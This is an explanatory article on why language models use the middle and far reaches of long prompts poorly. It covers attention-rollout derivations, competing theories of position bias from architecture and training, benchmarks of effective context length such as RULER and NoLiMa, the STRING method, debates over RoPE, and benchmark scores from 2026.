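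In ordinary use, a search program chooses the documents, and the answer may appear in several of them or in none. Liu and colleagues ran their test this way in 2023. Going from 20 retrieved documents to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3, although the larger set contained the answer more often. Parapar tested newer models with a real search program and found that the effects of document order and context size depended strongly on the model and on the quality of the search results. Conclusions from prompts with exactly one correct document did not always hold for real search results.

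## Why the start and end of a prompt carry more influence

Language models in 2023 tended to answer best when the useful passage was at the start or end of the prompt, and some small models still do. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is the design of the transformer, which gives some positions more ways to affect the answer than others, regardless of the text. The other is training, which may reward a model more for remembering some positions than others.

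### Tracing influence with attention rollout

A model predicts the next token from the last token's vector, so the design explanation depends on how much each earlier token contributes to that vector. One layer's attention weights aren't enough to determine this, because from the second layer on, each token's vector already includes information from the tokens before it. A token that attends to token 3, for example, also receives information that token 3 got from tokens 1 and 2.

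Attention rollout adds up these direct and indirect contributions by multiplying together the attention matrices of all the layers. Each matrix contains one layer's attention weights, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token attended to. The last row of the product gives each input token's share of the influence on the last token.

Take a text of four tokens in which every token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens:

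$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, each token has a share of 0.25 in the last token's vector. In the second layer, the last token again takes a quarter of every vector, but the vectors are now mixtures. Token 1 makes up all of its own vector, half of token 2's, a third of token 3's and a quarter of token 4's. Its share after two layers is therefore

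$$0.25 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 0.52$$

The other three tokens get 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. The first token has over eight times as much influence as the last, even though no attention weight favours the start.

This calculation leaves out the residual connection, which carries each token's old vector past the attention step. To include it, rollout replaces *A* with a weighted average of *A* and the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every token as it was:

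$$R = (1-\lambda)\,I + \lambda A$$

Here λ is the attention step's share of the new vector. With λ = 1/2, two layers give 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39. Influence is now highest at the two ends, because the last token keeps much of its own vector while the first still gains from the indirect routes. More layers change the picture again:

| Layers | λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
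| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1/10 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The U shape is gone by the tenth layer when λ = 1/2, but when λ = 1/10 it remains after ten layers and is gone after a hundred.

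In this basic form, rollout measures influence only roughly. It ignores the value matrices, which can shrink a token's contribution, and the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would change them. Rahimi and colleagues object that rollout does not measure what each position contributes to the prediction, so its results need checking against other measurements.

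### Collapse onto the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the collapse in the third row of the table doesn't depend on equal attention. With a causal mask and no residual connections, rollout influence moves entirely to the first token as layers are added, whatever the text, provided the model's matrices stay within certain size limits. After *t* layers, the share of token *j* is at most

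$$C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^t$$

where *C* is a constant below 1 and ε is a positive lower limit on the attention weights. That limit exists because softmax never gives a permitted token zero weight. In every layer, each token therefore takes in a little of the first token's vector. The first token can attend only to itself, so it never takes in anything from the others.

Letting each token attend only to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse of influence onto the first token but doesn't stop it, because information can still pass from one window to the next. If the first few tokens can all attend to each other, influence collapses onto that group instead.

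Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens work against the collapse. Wu and colleagues show this for ALiBi, with its penalty of *m* per token of distance. The number of indirect routes from a token to the last one grows with the distance *x* between them, while the penalty shrinks the contribution of each route. Combining the two gives an influence proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

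which peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. For *t* = 32, the peak is 49 tokens back with a slope of 1/2 and about 8,200 tokens back with a slope of 1/256. A real model combines heads with different slopes, so neither figure is a prediction for a particular model. But the formula explains how a penalty on distance in every layer can still leave distant tokens with the most influence overall.

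Trained models with dozens of layers do not show this collapse, and Wu and colleagues left the mismatch as an open problem.

### Three forces and a condition for collapse

Herasimchyk and colleagues resolved it by adding the residual connection. They proved that, because of the causal mask, adding a layer never reduces the combined influence of the first *k* tokens, for any *k*. They also proved that lowering λ in any layer never increases this influence, because more of each token's own vector survives, and that adding a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens never increases it either.

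The proofs assume that attention from later tokens falls further towards the end than attention from earlier tokens. In the averaged attention patterns of real models, this assumption failed in about 0.4% of comparisons for RoPE models and almost never for ALiBi models, each time by a tiny amount. The three forces don't guarantee a U shape, since one can outweigh the others.

If the sum of λ over all layers grows without limit, all influence eventually collapses onto the first token. If the sum stays finite, every token keeps some influence over its own vector. Any constant λ gives an unlimited sum, so a residual connection alone is not enough to prevent collapse, as the last row of the table illustrates. The sum stays finite only if λ shrinks quickly from layer to layer, for example as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which adds up to about 1.64.

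No model has infinitely many layers, so the theorem matters mainly as a guide to what to measure. A deep network in which each attention step changes the vectors only slightly can have a flatter profile than a shallow one with strong mixing. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate λ from the sizes of the vectors before and after the attention step:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert x^{\text{new}}\rVert + \lVert o\rVert - \lVert x\rVert}{2\,\lVert x^{\text{new}}\rVert}$$

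Suppose the incoming vector *x* has length 10 and the attention output *o* has length 2. If they point in the same direction, the new vector has length 12 and λ is 0.17. If they are at right angles, its length is about 10.2 and λ is 0.11.

### The test on trained models

The team tested the theory on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers, running each model on each of three collections of text. They measured each input token's influence by how much a small change in its vector affects the probability of the model's top prediction. They averaged the results over many 256-token texts (1,000 in the main test).

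For the ALiBi models, they then predicted this profile without using the text. They set every content-based attention score to zero, which left only the causal mask, the distance penalties and each layer's measured λ. This method doesn't work for RoPE, which acts by rotating the queries and keys, so for those models they averaged real attention patterns and included the value matrices.

Their measure of error is the average distance by which influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a share of the text's length. These are the errors for six of the models on one collection of web text:

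| Model | Encoding | No residual (λ = 1) | Fixed λ = 1/2 | Measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | ALiBi | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| MPT-7B | ALiBi | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| MPT-30B | ALiBi | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| BLOOM-176B | ALiBi | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | RoPE | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RoPE | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

Across all 30 combinations, the mean error was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half and 0.09 with the measured values of λ. On a text of 256 tokens, the average misplacement is about 158 tokens without residual connections and 23 with the measured values. The fixed value does badly for the same reason as in the four-token table, where ten layers were enough to move most of the influence to the first token.

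The ALiBi results are the stronger evidence that design shapes the average profile, because those predictions used no information about the words. The team also strengthened or weakened the attention step in six models. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether influence at the start and end would rise or fall.

A layer-by-layer measurement by Rahimi and colleagues seems at first to contradict the theory. In four models, they calculated how much the prediction depended on the vector at each position in each layer. The last fifth of the positions accounted for 30% to 40% of the total in early layers. That share grew with depth, and by the final layer the prediction depended almost entirely on the last word's vector. The start's share was largest in early layers.

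But by the later layers, the vectors near the end already contain information from the start. Because the model computes its prediction from the last token's vector, this measure would show any model relying almost entirely on recent tokens in its final layer. Rollout instead traces information back to its original position, so the two results are compatible. Rahimi and colleagues also found nearly identical profiles after scrambling the words, which supports the view that the average profile depends little on meaning.

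### The profile before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calls the test by Herasimchyk and colleagues partly circular because they measured λ in trained models, and training could have produced the values that give a U shape. To rule this out, Chowdhury studied networks with random weights.

In such a network, queries and keys are unrelated, so the expected attention scores are zero and attention is roughly equal across permitted tokens, as in the four-token example. RoPE makes no difference, since rotating random vectors gives equally random vectors. For a long text and attention alone, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at depth *x* (from 0 at the start to 1 at the end) after *H* layers:

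$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With two layers, a token 10% of the way through the prompt has an influence of 2.30, where 1 is an equal share. The value falls to 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 90%. A second formula adds the residual connection, which sharply increases the last token's influence.

Chowdhury compared the theory with an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The predicted and measured profiles ranked the positions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE barely changed the profile, and untrained GPT-2 models had similar profiles. A U-shaped profile can therefore arise without training or RoPE.

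However, this U is lowest just before the last token, while the accuracy curve is lowest near the middle. Chowdhury describes a dead zone in the middle that deepens with the factorial of the number of layers, but that holds only for attention without the residual connection, which lets information skip most of the attention steps. With 24 layers and λ = 0.1, the second formula gives 1.77 at 10% depth, 0.46 at 50% and 0.24 at 90%, while the very last token receives 8% of all influence. Token 3 likewise had the smallest share in the four-token example. Herasimchyk and colleagues also criticize the formula for describing a steady decline and a spike rather than a broad U.

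In the 2023 experiments, the question came after the last document, which was up to 100 tokens long, so a spike in influence on the final token can't explain why models used that document well. In the trained Qwen2-0.5B, high influence extended over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens. Chowdhury attributes this to training.

Training also added sharp peaks in influence at the boundaries between documents. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts without separators, only the trained model had a peak at each join. The ratio of the highest influence to the lowest rose from about 100 before training to about 1,000 afterwards. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training does not overcome the built-in bias, but the tenfold increase means much of the trained model's unevenness developed during training.

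Layer normalisation may also favour recent tokens more broadly. It rescales each token's vector to a standard size, usually before the attention step. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* that it produces a preference for recent tokens when combined with stacked layers of causal attention.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose all the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and the first layer averages them equally. Token *i* then holds the average of *i* vectors. If queries and keys are copies of these averages, the match between tokens *i* and *j* is 1/*i* for every earlier token *j*, so no position has an advantage. Rescaling the averages to equal length changes the match to $\sqrt{j/i}$. Token 100 then has a match of 0.995 with token 99, 0.5 with token 25 and 0.1 with token 1, because nearby tokens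 hold averages of almost the same text. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that Kim and colleagues' result concerns attention scores in the second layer, not influence through the whole network. Herasimchyk and colleagues' own model leaves out normalisation and still predicted the profiles well.

### A U-shaped curve from training tasks

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the curve to what a model has to remember during training. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from scratch on two tasks from research on human memory, using lists of 64 random nouns.

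In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In running span, it had to repeat only the last one to seven words. If each of those lengths is equally likely, the model must repeat the last word in every trial and the seventh from the end in one trial out of seven. It never has to repeat the first 57 words.

Models trained only on free recall remembered nearly every word, but tended to begin with the first word and continue in order. Those trained on running span did better on words closer to the end, as that task required. When the two GPT-2 models were trained on both tasks together, their recall of the full list became U-shaped, with words at the start and end recalled best. Their accuracy was also U-shaped on a fill-in-the-blanks task where some blanks could come from anywhere in the list and others came mostly from near the end.

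The model recalls the end of the list well because it had extra practice on the last seven words. Neither task favoured the start, so practice doesn't explain the advantage there. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to the way the network processes text. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, recalled the start of the list best. T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, recalled all positions about equally well. The explanation for the high recall at the start of the U-shaped curve therefore depends on the model's architecture.

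They also switched off the attention layers in which the first token drew at least 80% of the attention. Performance on free recall fell most for the first word, while performance on running span hardly changed. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U shape disappeared. Switching off a whole layer also removes everything else that layer does, so these results are only weak evidence about attention sinks themselves.

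Llama 3.2's results count against the idea that the U shape is the best response to these demands. After training on the same two tasks, the model still recalled the full list almost perfectly. It sometimes began its answers from the start of the list and sometimes from the end, but showed no other trace of the U. An uneven curve may therefore appear only when a model lacks the capacity to meet both demands fully.

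Wu and colleagues also found that training data affects which positions the networks favour. They trained small attention-only networks to find the one item among eight that matched a query. When the match was equally likely in any position, deeper networks favoured early items more, as the researchers' theory predicts, but the accuracy curve was not U-shaped. When the match was always first or last, two-layer networks with positional encodings had a U-shaped accuracy curve. When it was always in the middle, they learned to favour the middle.

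These experiments show that training can create or override a preference for certain positions, at least in small models on artificial tasks. They don't show that ordinary training text places the demands on a model that would lead it to favor the start and end of a prompt. Wu and colleagues point out that the structure of positional bias in natural language is still unclear.

*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked a much larger model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, as it continued training on long texts. In needle tests of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model was at first especially poor at predicting an answer hidden 30% to 80% of the way through the text. This weakness shrank substantially with further training, although the model remained a causal transformer.

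### Why uneven influence can give even accuracy

Most current language models are still transformers with causal masks and residual connections, yet the accuracy curve seen in 2023 has flattened. This suggests that these features don't fix how well a model answers from each position. For example, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured a U-shaped influence profile in the base version of Qwen3-8B, but in the October 2026 re-test the chat version's accuracy varied by only 3.5 points across positions in English. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions differ in training and the prompts differed in length.

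An influence profile averages over many texts, and in most of them nothing in the middle is especially important for the next word. Accuracy depends on what happens when something there is important. In the four-token example with λ = 1/2, token 3 has the lowest share of influence, 0.16. Suppose a question requires token 3, and in the second layer the last token gives it 90% of the attention and divides the rest equally among the others. The shares become 0.16, 0.15, 0.36 and 0.32, so token 3 has the most influence.

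If this happens in one text out of a hundred, token 3's average share rises only from 0.161 to 0.163. The average profile is still U-shaped, even though the model finds token 3 whenever it needs to. Neither theory of design claims that a U-shaped average rules this out. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and retrieval to future work, and Chowdhury says that the bias can be overcome and that the measurements don't directly indicate retrieval accuracy.

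The default profile could still affect answers when attention doesn't clearly favour the right passage. If twenty passages match a question about equally well, a built-in advantage for the first or last may determine which one the model uses. Better training would then reduce the effect of position by helping the model recognise the right passage, without changing the default. This would fit the flatter curves of larger and newer models.

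Design could also affect how quickly a model learns to use the middle of a prompt. Training adjusts a network by passing error signals back along the same routes that carried the information forward. Chowdhury argues that signals about the middle are therefore weaker, which slows this learning. This could explain why Hunyuan-A13B's weakness shrank only with further training. However, a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns from text near the start can also help it use text in the middle.

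### What evidence would decide

The most direct test would vary the position of the answer and record, on the same questions, how much the passage containing it influenced the response and whether the response was correct. If errors occur because passages in some positions have little influence by default, wrong answers should be most common in the positions where that default influence is lowest, and the right passage should have unusually little influence when the model answers incorrectly. If the passage has just as much influence on wrong answers as on correct ones, the problem is how the model uses the passage after finding it.

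Changing λ in a trained model would test the causal link. Herasimchyk and colleagues have already shown that strengthening or weakening the attention step shifts influence in the expected direction. The next experiment would measure whether accuracy shifts the same way, for example whether it improves on questions answered in the first document relative to those answered in the last. Changing λ can also make the model worse overall, so the experiment would have to compare accuracy between positions rather than overall scores.

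Researchers could test the training explanation by training copies of one model on the same documents while varying where the answers to training questions appear. Salvatore and colleagues' theory predicts that accuracy will be higher at the positions where answers appeared in training, with some extra advantage for the start. Wu and colleagues saw such an effect in a two-layer model given eight items, a much smaller setting than a language model searching thousands of tokens.

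An easier test is to measure the influence profile of each saved version of Hunyuan-A13B, because the model's weakness in the middle shrank from one version to the next. If the profile stayed equally U-shaped, the model learned to find facts in the middle despite its default. If the profile also flattened, training changed the default itself.

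## Why usable context is shorter than the advertised window

A model may accept a million tokens without using them well. Its effective context length is the longest input at which it still performs to a set standard, so this length depends on the task and the standard as well as on the model.

### RULER's threshold

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sets the standard for usable context at 85.6%, Llama-2-7B's score on prompts of 4,000 tokens. A model's score at each length is its average over 13 tasks of four types, with 500 examples per task.

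In the retrieval tasks, the prompt contains labelled numbers or codes, and the model has to return the right one, or all of several. In the hardest version, similar labelled codes fill the whole prompt. In variable tracking, the model reads scattered statements such as "X2 = X1" and lists every variable that has a given value. For the aggregation tasks, it has to find the most common words in a long list. The last type is ordinary questions about a short passage surrounded by irrelevant ones.

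Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models that advertised at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten met the standard at that length. The table shows six of the models, with lengths in thousands of tokens. The last column is a recalculation that replaces the fixed 85.6% with 85% of each model's own score at 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Advertised | Score at 4 | At 32 | At 64 | At 128 | Effective length | With own-score standard |
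|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | Over 128 | At least 128 |
| GPT-4 | 128 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 64 | 64 |
| GLM4 9B | 1,000 | 94.7 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 64 | At least 128 |
| Llama 3 70B, extended by Gradient AI | 1,000 | 95.1 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 16 | 64 |
| LWM 7B | 1,000 | 82.3 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | Under 4 | 16 |

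The extended Llama 3 missed the standard at 32,000 tokens by 0.2 points, and its effective length would be four times as long under the other standard. LWM failed at every length because it was weak even on short prompts, although it lost fewer points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens than most of the other models. The scores are therefore more informative than the effective length, which is only a rough summary of them.

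The models are long out of date, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing. Hsieh and colleagues studied Yi-34B, which accepts 200,000 tokens. It almost always found a single hidden number, but its accuracy fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when similar codes filled the prompt. When it failed, it often returned a code located near the right one. In one word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, it copied more than 80% of its output from the worked example at the start of the prompt. As prompts grew longer, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell towards its accuracy with no passages at all.

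RULER gives one score per context length, averaged over evidence positions, so it can't show whether distance, depth or total length caused a drop in score.

### Questions that share no words with the evidence

In most of RULER's retrieval tasks, the question repeats the label of the hidden number, so a model can find the number by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this help. One of its hidden sentences states that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make that connection while searching thousands of tokens of unrelated text.

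NoLiMa defines a model's effective length as the longest prompt at which it keeps at least 85% of its own score on very short prompts. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on very short prompts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Its effective length was 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of its advertised window. Most of the other models tested had lost more than half of their short-prompt score by 32,000 tokens.

Smaller open models still do badly on this test. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score falls from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's falls from 30.6% to 4.0%.

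Usable context also depends on how much text supports the answer. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) hid the answer among about 20,000 tokens of related but useless text and varied the amount of supporting material. For a question typed into Google, the smallest version was the one sentence that contained the answer, and the largest was its paragraph with four more on either side. Models did about equally well with either version until the useless text was added. All seven were then less accurate with the shorter evidence, and their accuracy depended more on its position. A model can therefore have a shorter effective length for a single figure in the board minutes than for a topic that fills two pages.

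### Long distances are rare in training

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, trace the shortfall to how seldom a model practises long distances. In a training text of *L* tokens, the number of token pairs at distance *d* is

$$f(d) = L - d$$

In a 2,048-token text, 2,047 pairs of tokens are one token apart, but only one pair is 2,047 tokens apart. The share of pairs separated by more than a fraction *x* of the text's length is about $(1-x)^2$, so about a quarter of all pairs are more than half the length apart, and about a sixteenth are more than three quarters apart.

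Short documents reduce these shares further, since a 500-token document has no pairs more than 499 tokens apart. For a whole collection *C* of documents *s*, the count becomes

$$f(d) = \sum_{s \in C} \max(|s| - d,\ 0)$$

If documents of every length up to *L* tokens were equally common, the share of token pairs separated by more than a fraction *x* of *L* would be about $(1-x)^3$. The longer half of distances would account for an eighth of pairs, and the longest quarter for 1.6%. An and colleagues counted pairs in SlimPajama, a public training collection, cut into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens. They found less than 20% in the longer half and less than 5% in the longest quarter.

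Even these counts overstate how much useful training a model gets, because a distant pair teaches it to use distant text only if the earlier token helps predict the later one. Qiao and colleagues found that few tokens depend strongly on distant text, even in long reports.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that the expected change in attention to a position during training is at most proportional to how often that position contributes to the training signal. But the model uses the same weights at every distance, so what it learns at short distances may carry over to long ones, and only experiments can show how much.

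### The pretraining runs

An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens of SlimPajama, one with a 2,048-token context window and the other with a 4,096-token window. After every 10 billion tokens of training, they measured how long an input each model could handle. They hid four six-digit numbers in a text and lengthened it in steps of 128 tokens until the model returned fewer than two of the numbers.

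The model with the 4,096-token window reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the model with the 2,048-token window needed about a trillion. This fits the number of token pairs at long distances in each model's training data. One full 4,096-token window contains 2,816 pairs of tokens that are 1,280 apart, while two full 2,048-token windows contain 1,536 in total. At shorter distances the counts are closer, and both models took around 300 billion tokens to reach an effective length of 1,024.

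An and colleagues plotted each model's effective length against how often that distance had occurred in its training, and the two curves nearly coincided. Both models reached an effective length of 1,280 after that distance had occurred about 100 billion times.

This is good evidence that practice matters, but it comes from two small models. An and colleagues could not directly control how often each distance occurred, so they changed the window and the amount of training. A longer window also gives a model practice at ignoring more irrelevant tokens, which could explain some of its advantage.

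Larger models fail in the same region. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 128,000-token window, got much worse when the hidden numbers were more than about 90,000 tokens from the question. In tests of 13 open models, most failures involved numbers in the first third of the input. This could also explain why Veseli and colleagues found that the advantage of text at the start fades as the input fills the window. When the window is nearly full, that text lies at the distances from the question that were least common in training.

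### STRING: reusing familiar distances

If rare distances are the problem, replacing them with common ones should help without further training. STRING, a method from An and colleagues, does this by changing only the distances that RoPE uses. Unlike position interpolation, it leaves nearby distances unchanged and works within the training length.

In a window of nine tokens, the last token's distances to all nine, from first to last, are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The method discards the rarest distances, here 6, 7 and 8. It then replaces them with more common ones by subtracting 3 from every distance of 3 or more, which gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0.

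The token three places back now has distance 0, as if it were closer than the immediate neighbour. To prevent this, the last step adds a small number *W* to all the shifted distances. With a shift of *S*, the complete rule is

$$d' = \begin{cases} d & \text{if } d < S \\ d - S + W & \text{if } d \ge S \end{cases}$$

An and colleagues set *S* to a third of the window and *W* to 128. In Llama 3.1, whose window is 131,072 tokens, the program treats a fact 120,000 tokens back as 76,437 tokens away, and it never uses a distance above 87,508. It computes attention to near and far tokens separately, then merges the results. It changes only the queries' position numbers, so it can reuse stored keys.

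The cost is that many distances now occur twice. A token 1,000 places back and one 44,563 places back both get the distance 1,000, so RoPE no longer distinguishes them. The scores rose anyway:

| Test | Model | Ordinary RoPE | STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden numbers | Average of seven models | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 81.7 |
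| | Qwen2 72B | 53.7 | 84.6 |
| InfiniteBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4 | 52.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 45.3 | 56.9 |

InfiniteBench covers novels, dialogue, code and other long material, but the average gains on it overstate how broadly the models improved. About 70% of the larger Llama's gain comes from one task, returning the value paired with a given key, where its score rose from 2.2 to 76.1. Its average gain on the other eight tasks was just under 4 points, and the smaller Llama's was under 2.

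Qwen2's 31-point gain, the largest on RULER, doesn't fit the explanation neatly either. According to Hsieh and colleagues, Qwen2 was trained on contexts of 32,000 tokens and reaches 128,000 by extrapolation. Many of the distances that STRING replaced, and some of the replacements, therefore never occurred in Qwen2's training.

On NoLiMa, the 2026 comparison found that STRING raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score over 4,000 to 32,000 tokens from 28.5 to 33.1, and Qwen3-4B's from 16.1 to 22.9. But even with STRING, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 38.0 at 4,000 tokens to 26.7 at 32,000. Rare distances seem to explain part of the problem in these models but leave much of it unexplained.

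A result from Modarressi and colleagues also supports this. They kept the hidden sentence within the last 2,000 tokens, at fixed distances from the question, and lengthened the text before it. Scores still fell. Such short distances are common in training, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the drop. The extra text must have hurt in some other way, perhaps by competing for attention. Whether length still hurts once a model has found the evidence is a separate question.

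### Whether RoPE itself weakens distant links

STRING also reduces the distances that RoPE encodes between far-apart pieces of text. If RoPE weakened links over distance, this would help even a model trained equally on all distances. Su and colleagues presented such a decay as an advantage of RoPE, and *Beyond Real* (2025) still lists it among RoPE's basic properties.

*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) attributes poor retrieval to a decay in how strongly attention favors similar tokens over random ones as their distance from the query grows. A larger RoPE base slows this decay, so each context length requires a minimum base. A model with a smaller base may keep its perplexity low but be unable to retrieve distant facts.

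In a simplified case, if the key is identical to the query and every pair of dimensions counts equally, the score at distance *d* is proportional to the average of $\cos(d\theta)$ over all pairs. With 64 pairs and the original base of 10,000, and with short-range fluctuations smoothed out, this average is about 0.43 at 100 tokens, 0.18 at 1,000 and slightly below zero at 10,000. With Llama 3's base of 500,000, it is still about 0.25 at 10,000 tokens.

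Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, object that trained queries and keys needn't look like this. They prove that if queries and keys are independent random vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance, so it doesn't decay. They also prove that for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest score at exactly that distance. For instance, in a single pair of dimensions that rotates by θ = 0.1 radians per token, a key that starts 0.3 radians ahead of the query matches it best three tokens back.

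The first proof doesn't address the claim about similar tokens, because it concerns independent random vectors, which are not similar. Barbero and colleagues' findings about Gemma 7B address it better. The model's queries and keys are largest in the slowest pairs, which barely rotate over a thousand tokens. The slowest pair in the example above still has a match of 0.99 at that distance. Gemma uses the fastest pairs mainly in a few heads that attend by position, for example to the previous token.

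So RoPE doesn't automatically cause decay, but Barbero and colleagues prove that even a slow pair eventually turns far enough to spoil a match based on meaning. Over 128,000 tokens, the slowest pair makes about two full turns with a base of 10,000, but only about a twenty-fifth of a turn with a base of 500,000. When the researchers left the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated in a 2-billion-parameter model, perplexity on Wikipedia fell slightly, from 4.46 to 4.44. That test used a window of 8,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether the change helps with long inputs.

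Relying on slow pairs also has a drawback. Chiang (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, found in three models that the dimensions RoPE rotates most do not help with questions about long texts. A head attending to distant tokens would then have fewer useful dimensions for telling tokens apart.

Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, describe a trade-off. If fast pairs contribute a lot to a score, a change of distance alone can make a query score the wrong token higher, but if they contribute little, the head can't distinguish neighbouring positions. For a given lead of one token over another, they derive a context length beyond which, under certain conditions, a head must have at least one of these faults. The theorem covers a single head in a single layer, so a model could still avoid both by using different heads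 to distinguish tokens and positions.

In tests of 49 task settings, reasoning tasks suffered mostly from the first fault and retrieval tasks from the second. Changing the strength of the fast pairs, without any training, raised accuracy by up to 20 points in Qwen3-8B and up to 25 in Llama-3.1-8B. Typical gains are smaller, but these results show that the balance a model learns in training is not always best for a given task.

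RoPE and uneven training probably interact to shorten the usable context. RoPE makes some distances harder to use, and training gives the least practice at the longest ones. RoPE can't be the whole explanation, because An and colleagues' models handled longer inputs as training went on, while their position encoding stayed the same. Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation either, if rescaling a few dimensions of a finished model recovers 20 points.

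### Scores in late 2026

The best models have improved very quickly on the harder retrieval tests. In one of these, multi-round coreference (MRCR), the model gets a long conversation that contains several identical requests, such as one for a poem about tapirs, each with a different reply. It then has to write a given string of characters and reproduce, say, the second poem after it. Mai and Attia explain in *HELM Long Context* that a response without the string scores zero, and any other is scored by how closely its text matches the right reply. This means a score of 90% doesn't show that nine in ten answers were right.

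The hardest common version of the test has eight such requests. In March 2026, the survey *Long Context Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. At a million tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%. GPT-5.2 had looked almost perfect on this kind of test, but its window ended at 256,000 tokens, short of the lengths at which GPT-5.4's scores fell.

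By the autumn, OpenAI had nearly closed the gap. The second test in this table, GraphWalks, fills the prompt with the connections of a large network. In its breadth-first version, the model must find the points it can reach from a starting point in a given number of steps. The figures for OpenAI's models come from the company's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and those for Anthropic's models come from Agentpedia, a website that credits them to Anthropic's own report.

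| Test | Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight requests | | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first | | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so scores at lower effort may be worse. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought GPT-6 Astra's results suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long context. That seems right for this kind of retrieval. But the final request in the test repeats the wording of the earlier request for a poem about tapirs, so a near-perfect score does not show how the model would do on a test like NoLiMa, where the question and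 the relevant text use different words.

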